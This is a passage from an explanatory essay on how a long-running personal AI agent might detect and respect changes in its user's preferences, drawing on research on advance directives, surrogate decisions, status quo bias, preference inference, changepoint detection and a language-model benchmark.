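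*Reasons for endorsing or rejecting self-binding directives in bipolar disorder* (Gergel, Das and colleagues, 2021) gives evidence on whether people want to be bound in this way. It reports a survey of people on a British charity's mailing list, which asked whether it is a good idea for a person to state in advance that others should follow her care plan when she is ill, even if she has turned against it by then. Of 932 respondents with bipolar disorder, 719 (77%) said definitely or probably yes, and 90 said no.

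The researchers also analyzed the written reasons of 565 respondents. Of the 463 who supported the idea, 411 said that illness distorts their thinking. Of the 65 who rejected it, 26 said their thinking when unwell was still valid, and 33 raised practical worries about drafting and using a directive. Supporters were somewhat more likely than opponents to have been compulsorily detained (36% against 25%), so experience of coercion had not generally turned people against the idea.

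These figures probably overstate how many people would sign a directive. Only 5.6% of the mailing list completed a questionnaire, and that figure includes carers. The question opened with "Some people think a 'self-binding statement' is a good idea", which may have encouraged respondents to say yes, and it did not mention compulsory treatment. Far fewer people have used the formal options English law already offers. *Advance Decision Making in Bipolar*, a systematic review, found two surveys in which 11% and 17% of people with bipolar disorder had recorded treatment requests in advance, and 10% and 6% had recorded refusals.

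More importantly for Ana, the respondents' main argument does not apply to every kind of change, because it depends on an illness that comes and goes. The person knows from experience what an episode does to her judgment, and when it passes she can say whether the others were right to overrule her. A bad night after a phone call about her father is a little like such an episode, but if Ana changes her mind about what children owe their parents, she may never return to her old belief and so never be able to approve of the agent's having held her to it.

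On the first day, Ana might tell the agent, "Never put him in a nursing home, whatever I say later." Or she might say, "If I ask you to move him, wait ten days, ask me again, and don't give notice or pay a deposit before then." If she writes "find him a home" in year three and regrets it by morning, either instruction protects her. If she writes it in year seven after months of thought, the second delays her by ten days, while the first makes the agent work against a decision she has made carefully. The delay provides most of the protection of the prohibition and does much less harm if her values have changed.

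A delay can also do harm, for example if a good nursing home has one free room and will not hold it. Ana could let the agent pay a refundable deposit during the wait. She could also name someone, perhaps her brother, who may shorten the wait. Gergel and colleagues report that the main worry about self-binding directives is how to be sure that the person's judgment is impaired when others step in. Clinicians can assess that in psychiatry, but a personal agent has only Ana's messages, so a rule that works without a diagnosis is safer.

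### What the law allows

An instruction meant to bind a principal later has limited legal force while she can still make her own decisions, because she can generally dismiss her agent. Ana could revoke the ten-day rule by switching the agent off and calling the nursing home herself. The law gives earlier instructions much more weight once the person can no longer decide.

A *power of attorney* is a document in which one person authorizes another to act for her. Traditionally it ended if she lost the capacity to make decisions, which is when many people need it. A *durable* power of attorney continues after that loss. The Uniform Power of Attorney Act of 2006, a model law that many US states have adopted, makes a power durable unless the document provides otherwise. Under the Act, the agent must be a legal person, so Ana could not appoint a piece of software, but she could appoint her brother,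 who could then use the software.

The Act requires the agent to follow the principal's reasonable expectations to the extent that the agent actually knows them, and otherwise to act in her best interest. The duty concerns her expectations and not merely the wording of the document, so an attorney who knows that Ana has changed her mind should not rely on an outdated instruction. But "actually knows" is a difficult test to apply to a program that has read ten years of her mail. The mail may contain a remark that contradicts an instruction, and it is unclear whether a program that has stored the remark knows it.

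The Act also treats some powers as too dangerous to grant in general terms. An attorney cannot make gifts, change who inherits an account or alter a trust unless the document expressly allows it. A preference record can follow the same rule, so that a broad instruction such as "look after Dad's care" would never authorize the sale of his house, however well a sale seemed to fit the purpose.

In England and Wales, the Mental Capacity Act 2005 lets an adult refuse specific medical treatments in advance. If she later lacks the capacity to decide, the refusal has the same force as one made at the time of treatment by someone with capacity. She can withdraw it at any time while she still has capacity, without putting the withdrawal in writing. Even if she never withdraws it, the refusal is no longer valid if she has since done something clearly inconsistent with it still being her fixed decision.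 It also does not apply if there are reasonable grounds to believe that circumstances have arisen that she did not anticipate and that would have affected her decision.

Both rules would work in Ana's record. One lets her conduct cancel an instruction she never formally withdrew, but the conduct must "clearly" conflict with the instruction, so a single angry message isn't enough. The other extends the list of reopening events to surprises nobody thought to list. To apply it, someone has to judge what would have affected her decision, which is much easier when the record includes her reason. Under the Act, a person can make a binding refusal of a treatment in advance but cannot oblige doctors to give one. That fits the finding that wishes to refuse treatment are generally more stable than wishes to receive it.

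### When the principal can no longer be asked

Over ten years, Ana might have a stroke or develop dementia. *A mixed methods investigation of end-of-life surrogate decisions among older adults* sets out the standard order that medical ethics has for such cases. If the patient left an advance directive, others should follow it. If she didn't, a surrogate, usually a close relative, should try to choose what she would have chosen, a standard called substituted judgment. When little is known about her wishes, the surrogate should choose what is best for her.

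Surrogates are only moderately good at substituted judgment. Researchers usually test this by asking patients which treatments they would want in hypothetical scenarios, such as a coma with little chance of recovery, and separately asking surrogates to predict the answers. In *How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?* (2007), Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler summarize *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers* (2006), their earlier review of 16 such studies. Across 2,595 pairs of patients and surrogates, the surrogates predicted correctly about 68% of the time. Howard et al. point out that random guessing would be right half the time.

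Surrogates chosen by the patients predicted their wishes no better than next of kin, and pairs who had discussed the patient's wishes did no better than pairs who had not. Individual studies have had mixed results on whether discussion helps. *Advance Care Planning in the Context of Dementia* lists a 1994 study in which prior discussion was associated with a 29% increase in accuracy, and a 1997 study in which surrogates predicted better after listening to the patient discuss her values. But *I Wish I Knew* describes research on couples in which advance care planning did not predict how well people knew their partner's wishes.

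Shalowitz and colleagues then compared surrogates, who had often known the patient for decades, with a rule that summarized what most Americans want and used no information about the individual. The rule predicted that patients want life-saving treatment if they have at least a 1% chance of ending up able to reason, remember and communicate, and otherwise do not. In the scenarios where a comparison was possible, the rule was right in 78.5% of cases and the surrogates in 78.4%. Both figures exceed 68%, probably because these scenarios were easier.

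That result suggests that before Ana's agent relies on a detailed picture of her built up over years, someone should test whether the picture predicts her choices better than knowing what most people in her position choose. But more than 90% of the scenarios in the original review concerned treatment to save or prolong life, where many people agree. Views about a father's care or a direct flight probably vary more, so personal knowledge could help more with those decisions.

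Rules like this one led to proposals for computer programs that predict what a patient would want. Early versions used survey answers from people of a similar age, religion or education. Critics objected that even an accurate program of this kind would treat a patient as a member of a group and ignore her own reasons. In response, *A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare* (Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, 2024) proposes a language model that learns from material about the individual patient. An agent with ten years of Ana's messages would have a lot of this material.

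Critics of the personalized version point out that the same model can contradict itself, and can give different answers when someone rewords the question politely. Some also hold that respecting a patient's autonomy requires understanding her reasons through knowing her, and that a statistical model cannot do this. In *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction* (2026), Earp and colleagues reply that relatives also make mistakes, so the fair question is which method makes fewer. They would test the model the way others have tested surrogates, on people who can still answer for themselves.

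They concede that no one can fully check a prediction about a patient who has lost capacity. She may have left no record of her view, and she cannot confirm the prediction now. If doctors withhold treatment and she dies, she never will. If she recovers, the illness may have changed her and therefore her answer.

The best evidence so far does not test the personalized design. Earp and colleagues cite a prototype that was accurate in up to 70.6% of cases, about as good as typical surrogates. But that prototype, introduced in *Machine Learning-Based Patient Preference Prediction* (2025), was trained on survey data from 1,811 people in Switzerland. It is a more sophisticated version of the population rule, so its accuracy is little evidence of what a model could learn from one woman's mail. *Patient preference predictors revisited* notes that no hospital or clinic had adopted a predictor of either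 kind 18 years after the first proposal.

People who have made decisions for a patient seem open to help but not to being replaced. In *Surrogate Perspectives on Patient Preference Predictors*, 21 of 26 experienced surrogates supported using a tool to predict the patient's preferences. The other five would not have used one because they had decided according to the patient's best interests. A major theme in the interviews was that surrogates should keep control of how the decision is made.

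Earp and colleagues pass on a suggestion from their critics that avoids much of the dispute. While the person is still well, the program could draft an advance directive for her to correct and approve. Ana's agent could do this with the whole record. It might write, "You have said that care at home is a duty. If you could no longer decide, would you want us to keep paying for it out of your savings?" The agent would record her answer as her own dated statement, so nobody would later have to guess what she wanted.

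Ana should also decide on the first day who takes over. She could write that if her doctors find she can no longer make decisions, the agent stops making new commitments, keeps paying her existing carers and bills, and sends the full record to her brother, who holds a durable power of attorney. He would need the date and reason for each instruction, including the retired ones, as much as the instruction itself. If Ana had dropped her objection to nursing homes at 53 and lost capacity at 54, a record that still opened with her objection from age 46 would lead him to the wrong decision.

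## What behavior can show once the agent makes the choices

Ana will rarely announce that an entry in her record is out of date. More often the agent will notice that she has begun to act differently and will have to work out why. Suppose that in year five it proposes a $200 connecting flight to her brother's city, as it has many times before, and she refuses three such offers in a row. At least seven explanations fit:

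- Less money: her salary has fallen, and $200 is now too much.
- A new belief: she has read that the airline has a poor safety record.
- A changed priority: her time now matters more to her than the fare.
- A changed value: she has come to think flying is wrong because of its emissions.
- A mood: she is still angry about her night in an airport.
- An error: the app has a new layout, and she presses "decline" when she means to confirm.
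- Another person: someone else is using her account.

The agent would learn which explanation is right by changing one feature of the offer at a time, but not from a fourth refusal of the same offer.

| Explanation | $150 connecting flight, same airline | $320 direct flight, same airline | $200 connecting flight, another airline | The original offer a month later | What Ana says when the agent calls |
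|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Less money | Accepts | Refuses | Refuses | Refuses | Knows she refused |
| New belief | Refuses | Refuses | Accepts | Refuses | Knows she refused |
| Changed priority | Refuses | Accepts | Refuses | Refuses | Knows she refused |
| Changed value | Refuses | Refuses | Refuses | Refuses | Knows she refused |
| Mood | Refuses | Refuses | Refuses | Accepts | Knows she refused |
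| Error | Refuses | Refuses | Refuses | Refuses | Thinks she accepted |
| Another person | Unpredictable | Unpredictable | Unpredictable | Unpredictable | Never saw the offers |

Any two rows differ in at least one column, so these five observations can distinguish any two causes in the table. But the table covers only one cause at a time. If Ana's salary has fallen and she also values her time more, she may refuse all four flights, just as she would if she objected to flying. Offering her a cheap direct flight would distinguish these two explanations, because she would refuse it only if she objected to flying.

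The agent can run these tests easily because each proposal takes only a moment of Ana's attention. It has no equivalent test for her father's care, because it cannot vary the price of a nursing home each month to see what she does.

### Constant tastes and changed constraints

Stigler and Becker (1977), in *De Gustibus Non Est Disputandum*, argue that economists should look beyond changes in taste when they explain behavior. They treat tastes as stable over time and similar between people, and explain changes in behavior by changes in prices and incomes. They define prices and incomes broadly enough to include a person's time and skills.

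One of their examples is music. People who listen to a lot of good music often come to want more of it, which looks like a growing taste. Stigler and Becker suppose instead that the listener wants "music appreciation", which she produces from her time and her skill as a listener. Each unit costs her

value of an hour / appreciation produced per hour − value of the skill she gains for later

Suppose an hour is worth $10 to her. As a beginner she gets one unit of appreciation from it, and with practice she gets two. Leaving the second term aside, the cost of a unit falls from $10 to $5, so she consumes more although her taste hasn't changed. They explain heroin use by a rising cost instead. Each use reduces the euphoria that later doses produce, so euphoria becomes more expensive. A user whose demand for euphoria hardly responds to price then takes more heroin and gets less euphoria.

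Ana's switch to direct flights counted earlier as a change in priorities, because the value she put on an hour rose from $10 to $40. Stigler and Becker would ask what made her hours scarcer. If it was her father needing her in the evenings, her circumstances changed, and she may go back to connecting flights when he needs her less. An agent would do well to look for such causes first, since it can check for them in a calendar or a bank balance.

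But this approach can redescribe almost any change. When Ana stops believing that children owe their parents care at home, someone could say that she always wanted to be a good daughter and has learned that a nursing home is a better way to be one. That explanation fits her behavior as well as a change of values does. If the nursing home turns out badly, the two explanations predict different things, because if Ana had only changed her mind about nursing homes, she should want her father back at home. But the agent would see that difference only after he had moved.

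Stigler and Becker concede that their thesis "does not permit of direct proof" and defend it by pointing to what it explains. They apply it to widespread or persistent behavior, so it is less convincing as an explanation of one woman's decision about her father.

### Why a preference for simple explanations does not help

Stigler and Becker assume that people choose well, given their constraints. Without that assumption, behavior reveals even less about what someone wants. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, divide the explanation of behavior into two parts. A *reward function* scores each action in each situation, and so represents what the person wants. A *planner*, which includes all the person's biases and mistakes, turns the reward function into behavior, and an observer sees only that behavior.

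Any reward function is compatible with any behavior, given a suitable planner. The proof uses a planner that ignores the reward function and always produces that behavior.

Suppose Ana refuses every connecting flight and accepts every direct one. Here are four explanations:

| How she chooses | What she wants | What the agent should book |
|---|---|---|
| She always picks the best option | Direct flights: whatever she does scores 1, and the alternative scores 0 | Direct |
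| She always picks the worst option | Connecting flights: whatever she does scores −1, and the alternative scores 0 | Connecting |
| She follows a fixed habit, whatever she wants | Nothing: every action scores 0 | Either |
| She usually picks what suits her, but overreacts to bad trips | To save time, at about $40 an hour | Direct, unless it costs far more |

All four predict the behavior the agent has seen. More observation may not help. Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the observer already knows what the person would do in every situation, and even then the behavior fits more than one reward function. Whatever the agent does, its loss is at least half the worst possible loss under some reward function that fits the behavior.

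The paper's main result is that choosing the simplest explanation doesn't rule out strange ones like the second. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces an explanation. Every explanation has to reproduce Ana's behavior, so none can be much shorter than a plain description of that behavior. The first three consist of such a description plus a few lines of code, so they are about as short as an explanation can be. The fourth is the sensible one, but it is probably longer because it has to specify how strongly she overreacts and when.

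Even an agent that had found the fourth explanation could reverse both parts of it, so that Ana wants to waste time and reliably fails to. The reversed explanation predicts the same behavior and is almost exactly as short.

The result depends on the programming language used to measure program length, since someone could design a language in which the sensible explanation is the shortest. Armstrong and Mindermann rule this out by considering only "reasonable" languages, in which operations such as reversing a sign are short. They also argue, but do not prove, that sensible explanations are long. They point out that describing a bias precisely takes a lot of detail, and that people disagree about which choices are rational.

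### Assumptions that make inference possible

People work out what others want all the time. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that to do this, people must share assumptions about what others are likely to want and how they go wrong, and that observation alone cannot supply these assumptions. An agent also needs some of these *normative assumptions*, as Armstrong and Mindermann call them.

A common one is that people usually choose what they prefer and make more mistakes when the options are close. Applied to Ana's flights, it gives

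probability of choosing the direct flight = 1 / (1 + *e*^(−*β* × advantage))

The advantage is how much better the direct flight is for her in dollars, and *β* is how reliably she chooses the better flight. With the fares used earlier, the direct flight is $70 worse for her if she values an hour at $10, and $80 better if she values it at $40. With a *β* of 0.02, she would choose the direct flight 20% of the time in the first case and 83% in the second.

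Suppose the agent starts with odds of 10 to 1 against her having moved to $40. Each direct flight she chooses multiplies the odds in favor by about 4.2, so three in a row bring them to about 7 to 1 in favor. This assumes that *β* is positive, and the agent cannot determine its sign from the choices alone. If *β* is −0.02, which describes someone who tends to choose what is worse for her, the same three choices bring the odds to about 1,000 to 1 against.

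Ana's agent would also need to assume that she generally means what she says when she is calm, because speech is behavior too and without that assumption could fit any reward function. It should treat choices she makes late at night or just after a bad trip as weaker evidence. It should expect her values to change slowly, as the studies that followed the same people over years suggest.

Any of these assumptions can be wrong. The formula above treats mistakes as random, so the agent can misread a systematic mistake as a preference. If Ana always taps the first flight on the screen, the agent will infer that she strongly prefers whichever airline the app lists first.

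### What delegation does to the evidence

The calculation also requires Ana to choose between flights, which is the work she delegated. Once the agent books for her, it sees mainly her overrides, her complaints and her silence. She overrides a booking only if she reads the confirmation, dislikes it and thinks it's worth the trouble to say so. She can also object only to what she sees, so she may reject a long connection but won't complain that the agent failed to consider a train she has never heard of.

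Ana's silence about a booking is weaker evidence that she approves of it when she is less likely to have read the confirmation. Suppose the agent thinks there is a 20% chance that a travel entry is out of date, and that Ana would object to 80% of the bad bookings she noticed. In the first month she reads 90% of confirmations, so a bad booking would pass without comment 28% of the time, and one silent acceptance lowers the chance that the entry is out of date from 20% to 6.5%. In year four she reads 10% of confirmations, so a bad booking would pass without comment 92% of the time, and one silent acceptance lowers the chance from 20% to only 18.7%.

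Ten silent acceptances in year four would lower it to about 10% if she decided separately each time whether to read the agent's mail. But if she has set up a filter that archives that mail, the silences shouldn't lower it at all, however many there are.

### Whether silence means consent

Retirement accounts offer a large-scale test because people can choose once and then leave the arrangement alone for decades. Samuelson and Zeckhauser (1988), in *Status Quo Bias in Decision Making*, describe a US retirement system for teachers and academics that had about 850,000 participants in 1986. Each year, participants could change at no cost how they divided new contributions between a stock fund and a fund of bonds, loans and real estate. In a survey, only 28% had ever done so after an average of 12 years, which is less than 2.5% a year.

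*The Inattentive Participant* (Mitchell, Mottola and colleagues, 2006) found much the same in more recent data. It followed 1.2 million people with workplace retirement accounts through 2003 and 2004. Over those two years, 80% made no trades and another 11% made just one, while the US stock market rose by 43%.

In a market like that, people's portfolios change even when they do nothing. Suppose someone starts with 60% in stocks and 40% in bonds, stocks rise by 43%, and bonds stay flat. Without new contributions, she ends up with 68% in stocks, a riskier mix than the one she chose. Similarly, the arrangements Ana doesn't comment on in year six may have become very different from anything she approved.

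Before counting trades, Mitchell and colleagues tried to remove those caused by employers closing a fund. Removing them cut the average from 0.76 trades per account to 0.60. An agent reading Ana's travel history likewise has to exclude the choices it made itself. A long run of connecting flights is little evidence of her taste if the agent picked them all.

None of this proves that the silent participants were unhappy with what they had. Mitchell and colleagues leave open why so few people traded, and Samuelson and Zeckhauser note that someone may keep an arrangement because she still likes it. To test this, they compared people who had just made a choice with people who had made it years before. Harvard employees could switch health plans every year, but only about 3% did. If the others were staying out of preference, new employees of the same age should have chosen similar plans. In 1986,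 these were the shares in the main Blue Cross/Blue Shield plan, which had dominated at the start of the decade:

| Age | Enrolled in 1985 or 1986 | Enrolled in 1979 or earlier |
|---|---|---|
| 21–31 | 6.4% | 27.4% |
| 32–41 | 12.4% | 33.0% |
| 42–51 | 22.7% | 43.1% |
| 52–61 | 24.7% | 50.0% |

If longer-standing employees choosing afresh would have chosen as the newcomers did, between 47% and 77% of those in Blue Cross, depending on age, would have been in another plan. That estimate is probably too high, because many of them would have had to leave their doctor, a good reason to stay that newcomers lacked. When Blue Cross introduced a cheaper plan that kept the free choice of doctor, about 5% of all enrollees moved to it from the main plan within a year. Some of the silent members evidently valued what they had and were willing to act when a suitable alternative was easy to adopt.

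The overall pattern of choices can change a lot over a long enough period. In the retirement system Samuelson and Zeckhauser studied, which TIAA runs, the share of participants who split their contributions equally between the traditional fund and the stock fund fell from 46.2% in 1986 to 11.6% in 2000 (TIAA, 2017). New participants who chose differently could have caused much of that drop, so it does not show that individuals had become attentive.

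People may also stay with a default because they take it as advice. Madrian and Shea (2001), in *The Power of Suggestion*, studied automatic enrollment of new employees in a retirement plan. Participation more than doubled, according to Chicago Booth's *Savings in America*. A substantial fraction also kept the contribution rate and fund the employer had set, although few employees hired earlier had chosen that combination. Madrian and Shea attribute this partly to inertia and partly to employees taking the default as investment advice. Ana may likewise accept the agent's hotel because she assumes the agent has compared it with others, when the agent is booking it because she has never objected.

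Silence is weak evidence of consent in a long delegation. It counts for more when the agent knows that Ana opened the message, when she could have objected with one tap, and when she has recently objected to something else. The trips she still books herself, perhaps for work, are better evidence of her preferences because she chooses them without seeing the agent's default. If she books direct flights herself but silently accepts connecting flights from the agent, the travel entry is probably out of date.

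### When the person is still learning what she likes

Even Ana's own choices can mislead the agent if she makes them before she knows what she likes. *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* (Chan, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2019) adapts a standard problem to study this, in which someone repeatedly chooses between slot machines with unknown payouts. In each round, the person asks a robot for a machine, the robot decides which one to play, and only the person sees the payout.

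In Ana's case, the choice might be among hotels in her brother's city. If she already knew which one she liked but sometimes clicked on the wrong one, the agent could book the hotel she asked for most often. Chan and colleagues prove that the total loss from doing this stays limited, however long the arrangement lasts.

The same rule can fail permanently when the person is learning. Suppose Ana knows one decent hotel and tries another that is usually better, but gets a noisy room. She asks for the first hotel again, and the agent books it from then on because it is her most frequent request. She never discovers that the noisy room was bad luck. The agent can avoid this by occasionally booking each alternative, less often as time passes. Chan and colleagues prove that such a rule leads to the best option almost all the time, provided the person asks most often for whichever option has been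 best so far.

They also ran simulations with four machines, 50 rounds and five strategies that a learner might follow. Under four of the five strategies, a robot that assumed the person already knew what she liked left her worse off than having no robot. One simulated person usually asked for the best machine so far and sometimes tried one at random. Compared with having no robot, she won 2.13 more times per 50 rounds with a robot that modeled her learning correctly, and 3.95 fewer times with a robot that treated her as an expert.

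Early choices were especially misleading. Under three of the five strategies, a robot that assumed the person was an expert had worse estimates of the payouts after five requests than before it saw any.

These tests used only simulated people, who were learning about fixed tastes because the payouts never changed. Ana may be learning about her tastes, but they may also change, and either can make her switch hotels. If she is learning, she should switch less often as she gains experience, so a sudden switch after years of contentment is more likely to reflect a real change in taste. The agent can reasonably experiment now and then with hotels, but not with her father's carers, and its experiments may shape what she comes to like, a problem discussed in a later section.

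The simulations also suggest a remedy. One of the easiest people to help was a poor learner who stayed with a machine after a win and switched after a loss. The robot could infer from her requests exactly how the last round had gone, and with its help she did almost as well as the best learner did alone. Ana could give her agent the same information by rating each hotel after her stay. The agent could then record her early bookings as trials, with her reaction to each, and enter a preference only after she had tried several hotels.

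## Methods for detecting a shift, and how well current models do

Suppose Ana normally overrides one in twenty of the bookings she looks at, and this month she overrode two out of ten. Even if her preferences haven't changed, a month like this will happen about once a year by chance. The agent needs a rule for telling such a month from the start of a lasting shift. Statisticians call this *changepoint detection*. In *Beyond boundaries*, Bartroff and Tartakovsky (2024) quote a definition from a popular book by the statistician Gary Lorden and a co-author: "the determination that a definite change has occurred, as opposed to normal fluctuations". The same methods can be applied to a stream of overrides and acceptances.

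### Discounting old evidence

The simplest method gives recent decisions more weight than old ones. The agent keeps a running estimate of Ana's override rate and revises it after each decision she looks at:

new estimate = (1 − *a*) × old estimate + *a* × result

The result is 1 for an override and 0 for an acceptance, and *a* sets how fast old decisions lose weight. Suppose her true rate rises from 5% to 15%. With an *a* of 0.05, the estimate covers half that distance in about 14 decisions on average. But a single override lifts it from 5% to almost 10%, so it also jumps when her true rate hasn't changed. With an *a* of 0.01, one override lifts it only to about 6%, but the estimate needs about 69 decisions on average to cover half the distance.

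*CAPTURE* (Hossain, Shayoni and Morol, 2026) applies the same idea to stored statements. The system multiplies its confidence in a statement by *e*^(−*γt*), where *t* is the number of days since anything last supported it. *γ* is 0.01 for stable values, 0.1 for preferences tied to a context and 0.5 for temporary goals. Leaving aside a further adjustment that the system learns, confidence halves after about 69 days, 7 days and 1.4 days respectively.

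Different rates for different kinds of preference make sense, but these rates would not suit Ana. Her conviction about home care would count as a stable value, and if she didn't mention it for a year, the agent would have less than 3% of its original confidence left, even though people rarely restate their deepest convictions. The researchers chose the rates for simulated histories of 12 to 20 turns, and an agent with a ten-year delegation would need much slower ones. Discounting also makes the agent less sure of an old entry without giving it any evidence that the entry is wrong.

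### The cumulative sum test

The cumulative sum test, which the statistician E. S. Page introduced in 1954, accumulates evidence for a specific shift and raises an alarm when there is enough. For Ana's travel bookings it has four steps:

1. Choose the normal override rate (5%) and the rate that would indicate a shift (15%).
2. Score each decision by the logarithm of how much likelier it is at the second rate. An override scores ln(0.15/0.05) = ln 3, or 1.10. An acceptance scores ln(0.85/0.95), or −0.11.
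3. Add the score to a running total, and set the total back to 0 whenever it falls below 0.
4. Raise an alarm when the total reaches a chosen level, such as 4.

Without the reset in the third step, the total would fall far below zero over the four years Ana was content, and she would have to override dozens of bookings to bring it back to zero.

After the shift, the total rises by an average of 0.15 × 1.10 − 0.85 × 0.11, or about 0.070, per decision, so it needs about 4 / 0.070 = 57 decisions to reach the alarm level of 4. If Ana looks at ten decisions a month, the agent notices the change after almost six months. This estimate is only approximate. A direct calculation, starting from a total of 0, gives an average of 49 decisions, mainly because the reset limits how much a run of acceptances can lower the total.

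A lower alarm level catches the shift sooner but produces more false alarms:

| Alarm level | Delay by the approximation | Calculated average delay | Average time between false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 28 decisions | 22 decisions | 150 decisions (15 months) |
| 3 | 43 decisions | 36 decisions | 520 decisions (4 years) |
| 4 | 57 decisions | 49 decisions | 1,500 decisions (13 years) |
| 5 | 71 decisions | 63 decisions | 4,200 decisions (35 years) |

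The rate of one false alarm in 13 years applies to a single entry. If the agent watches 20 entries, each with ten visible decisions a month, an alarm level of 4 produces a false alarm about every eight months. A level of 2 produces one about every three weeks, so often that Ana would soon stop answering the agent's questions.

Raising the alarm level increases the delay much more slowly than the time between false alarms. In the table, each extra point adds about 14 decisions of delay and roughly triples the time between false alarms. *Quickest Change Detection for Unnormalized Statistical Models* (2023) gives the general formula: when false alarms are rare, the delay is approximately the logarithm of the average time between them, divided by the average gain per decision after the shift. According to *Window-Limited CUSUM for Sequential Change Detection* (2022), the cumulative sum test has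 the shortest worst-case average delay of all methods with at least a given average time between false alarms.

That guarantee depends on the agent knowing both rates. If Ana's override rate rises to only 10%, the average gain per decision is 0.010 instead of 0.070, and the alarm may take years.

The agent should also count only decisions Ana has looked at. Suppose she reads half of the booking confirmations and the agent counts the unread ones as acceptances. After the shift she overrides 15% of the bookings she reads, which is 7.5% of all bookings. At that rate the total falls on average, because it rises only when overrides exceed about 9%. The agent would then go on booking connecting flights for years, while its log appeared to show that she was satisfied. If it counts only what she reads, the test works, but at two such decisions a month, 57 decisions take more than two years.

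### Bayesian online changepoint detection

An alarm doesn't show how likely it is that something changed. Adams and MacKay (2007), in *Bayesian Online Changepoint Detection*, calculate this probability after every observation. Their method tracks the *run length*, the number of observations since the last change. The agent doesn't know the run length, so it spreads its belief over all the possibilities. For each one it keeps a count of the overrides and acceptances since the supposed change, and then repeats these steps:

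1. Use each count to predict how likely the next decision is to be an override.
2. Observe the decision, and multiply the probability of each run length by the probability it gave to what happened.
3. Move a fixed share of the total, 1/*λ*, to a run length of 0, which means that a new pattern starts with the next decision. Every other run grows by one.
4. Rescale the probabilities so that they add up to 1, and update the counts.

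The parameter *λ* is the number of observations the agent expects between changes. If the agent sees ten decisions a month, a *λ* of 120 means it expects one change a year.

Suppose Ana has overridden 10 of 200 bookings, and the agent is sure that this is all one pattern. For a new pattern it would start by expecting one override in ten, and give that expectation as much weight as ten decisions. She now overrides four bookings in a row. The old pattern gave the first of these a probability of 5%, and a new pattern would have given it 10%. If a new pattern did begin there, each further override becomes less surprising: the probabilities rise to 18%, 25% and 31%, while the old pattern still gives the fourth override less than 7%. The probability that the pattern has changed since the four overrides began therefore grows quickly:

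| Overrides in a row | Change expected once a year (*λ* = 120) | Change expected once in ten years (*λ* = 1,200) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 0.2% |
| 2 | 6% | 0.7% |
| 3 | 21% | 3% |
| 4 | 55% | 11% |

If she accepts the fourth booking instead, the probability in the middle column slips from 21% to 18%.

The same four overrides lead to different conclusions because the agent started with different base rates. *Bayesian Online Change Point Detection for Baseline Shifts* (2022) describes *λ* as the setting that adjusts the method's sensitivity. The studies of how much people change over the years could help set it, with a short interval for everyday tastes and a long one for basic values. But none of them measured the time between changes in one person's travel habits, so any figure would be a guess at first.

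This method also estimates when the change happened. After the fourth override, if Ana's wishes have changed, the new pattern probably began with the first of the four. If she later confirms the change, the agent has a good idea which bookings to disregard when working out what she wants now.

Adams and MacKay demonstrated the method on measurements from the drilling of a well, daily returns of the Dow Jones stock index from 1972 to 1975, and the dates of fatal coal mine explosions over more than a century. In the well data, the estimated run length dropped to zero where the measurements visibly jumped. They present these results as charts and do not report how often the method missed a change or flagged one that never happened.

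The method assumes that observations within a run are independent of one another, and that the new pattern is unrelated to the old one. Ana's bookings break both assumptions. She could make four overrides in one angry evening that amount to a single piece of evidence. And if she wants direct flights every winter and cheap ones every summer, the method learns her preference from scratch each season.

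All three methods show at most that overrides have become more common. None can identify the reason, such as a lower salary, a mood or a new value. They also need a steady supply of similar decisions, which the care of Ana's father does not provide. In that case, the agent has to infer any change from what Ana says.

### Inferring a change from conversation

HorizonBench, the benchmark for which Li and colleagues surveyed people over 13 weeks, tests whether language models can detect a shift in a user's preferences. It uses synthetic conversations. A program first sets a simulated user's preferences and the life events that will change them, and a language model then writes six months of conversation between the user and an assistant. When a life event comes up, the user doesn't say how it has changed her preferences. In some histories, the new preference appears in later conversations.

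One simulated user runs a restaurant in Philadelphia. After a breakup, she tells the assistant that she likes to be comforted with stories. Over the next two months, a fire damages the restaurant, the community rebuilds it, and she wins a heritage award. By then, according to the program, she prefers step-by-step plans. The night before a radio debate, she asks for a boost of confidence, and the model under test must choose among five replies. The correct one is a three-step plan, and one of the others is a story, which she would have liked in September.

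The benchmark has 4,245 such questions about 360 users, and 59% of them concern a preference that has changed. Each history is about 163,000 tokens long (tokens are the pieces of words that language models process), roughly the length of a 400-page book.

Li and colleagues tested 25 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. The best, Claude Opus 4.5, chose correctly 52.8% of the time. Ten models scored below the 20% expected from random guessing.

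Scores that low partly reflect how the researchers picked the questions. They gave each candidate question to five models without the conversation history and kept the 9.4% that all five answered wrongly. This filter removes questions a model could answer from general knowledge, but it also removes cases where the obvious answer happens to be right. When they relaxed it to three wrong answers out of five, average accuracy rose by 11.9 points. The scores are useful for comparing models, but they don't measure the share of real users an assistant would misjudge.

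Li and colleagues looked at which wrong answers the models chose, to separate outdated beliefs from other mistakes. Where a preference had changed, one of the four wrong options matched the old preference, so models would choose it in 25% of their wrong answers if their mistakes were spread evenly. They chose it in 29.2% on average, and all 25 models were above 25%. On average, they were also 2.7 points less accurate on changed preferences than on unchanged ones.

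Both effects are modest, and the first varies with which of three language models wrote the conversations. The outdated option drew 38.2% of wrong answers on conversations written by OpenAI's o3, but only 25.7% on those by Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 24.6% on those by Gemini 3 Flash, about what would be expected if wrong answers were spread evenly across the incorrect options. The accuracy gap is more consistent, at 2.5 to 2.9 points for all three sets of conversations. But the tested models averaged only 27.9% accuracy even on preferences that had not changed, so most of their failures on this benchmark have a cause other than failing to update.

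A smaller experiment, with 200 questions and two newer models that were not among the 25, gives stronger evidence about updating. Li and colleagues first cut the history down to the relevant conversations, which did not help. GPT-6 Astra scored 27.0%, against 28.5% with the full history, and Gemini 4 Argon scored 58.0%, against 63.5%. They then added one sentence in which the user said how her preference had changed. GPT-6 Astra gained 22 points and Gemini 4 Argon gained 11. A paraphrase that never named the new preference worked almost as well, so the models weren't just matching words. The models often failed to infer a changed preference from a life event, but they could use the change when the user stated it.

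Even when the change was stated, GPT-6 Astra was right only about half the time. An agent can't assume it will act on Ana's new wishes just because she has told it about them.

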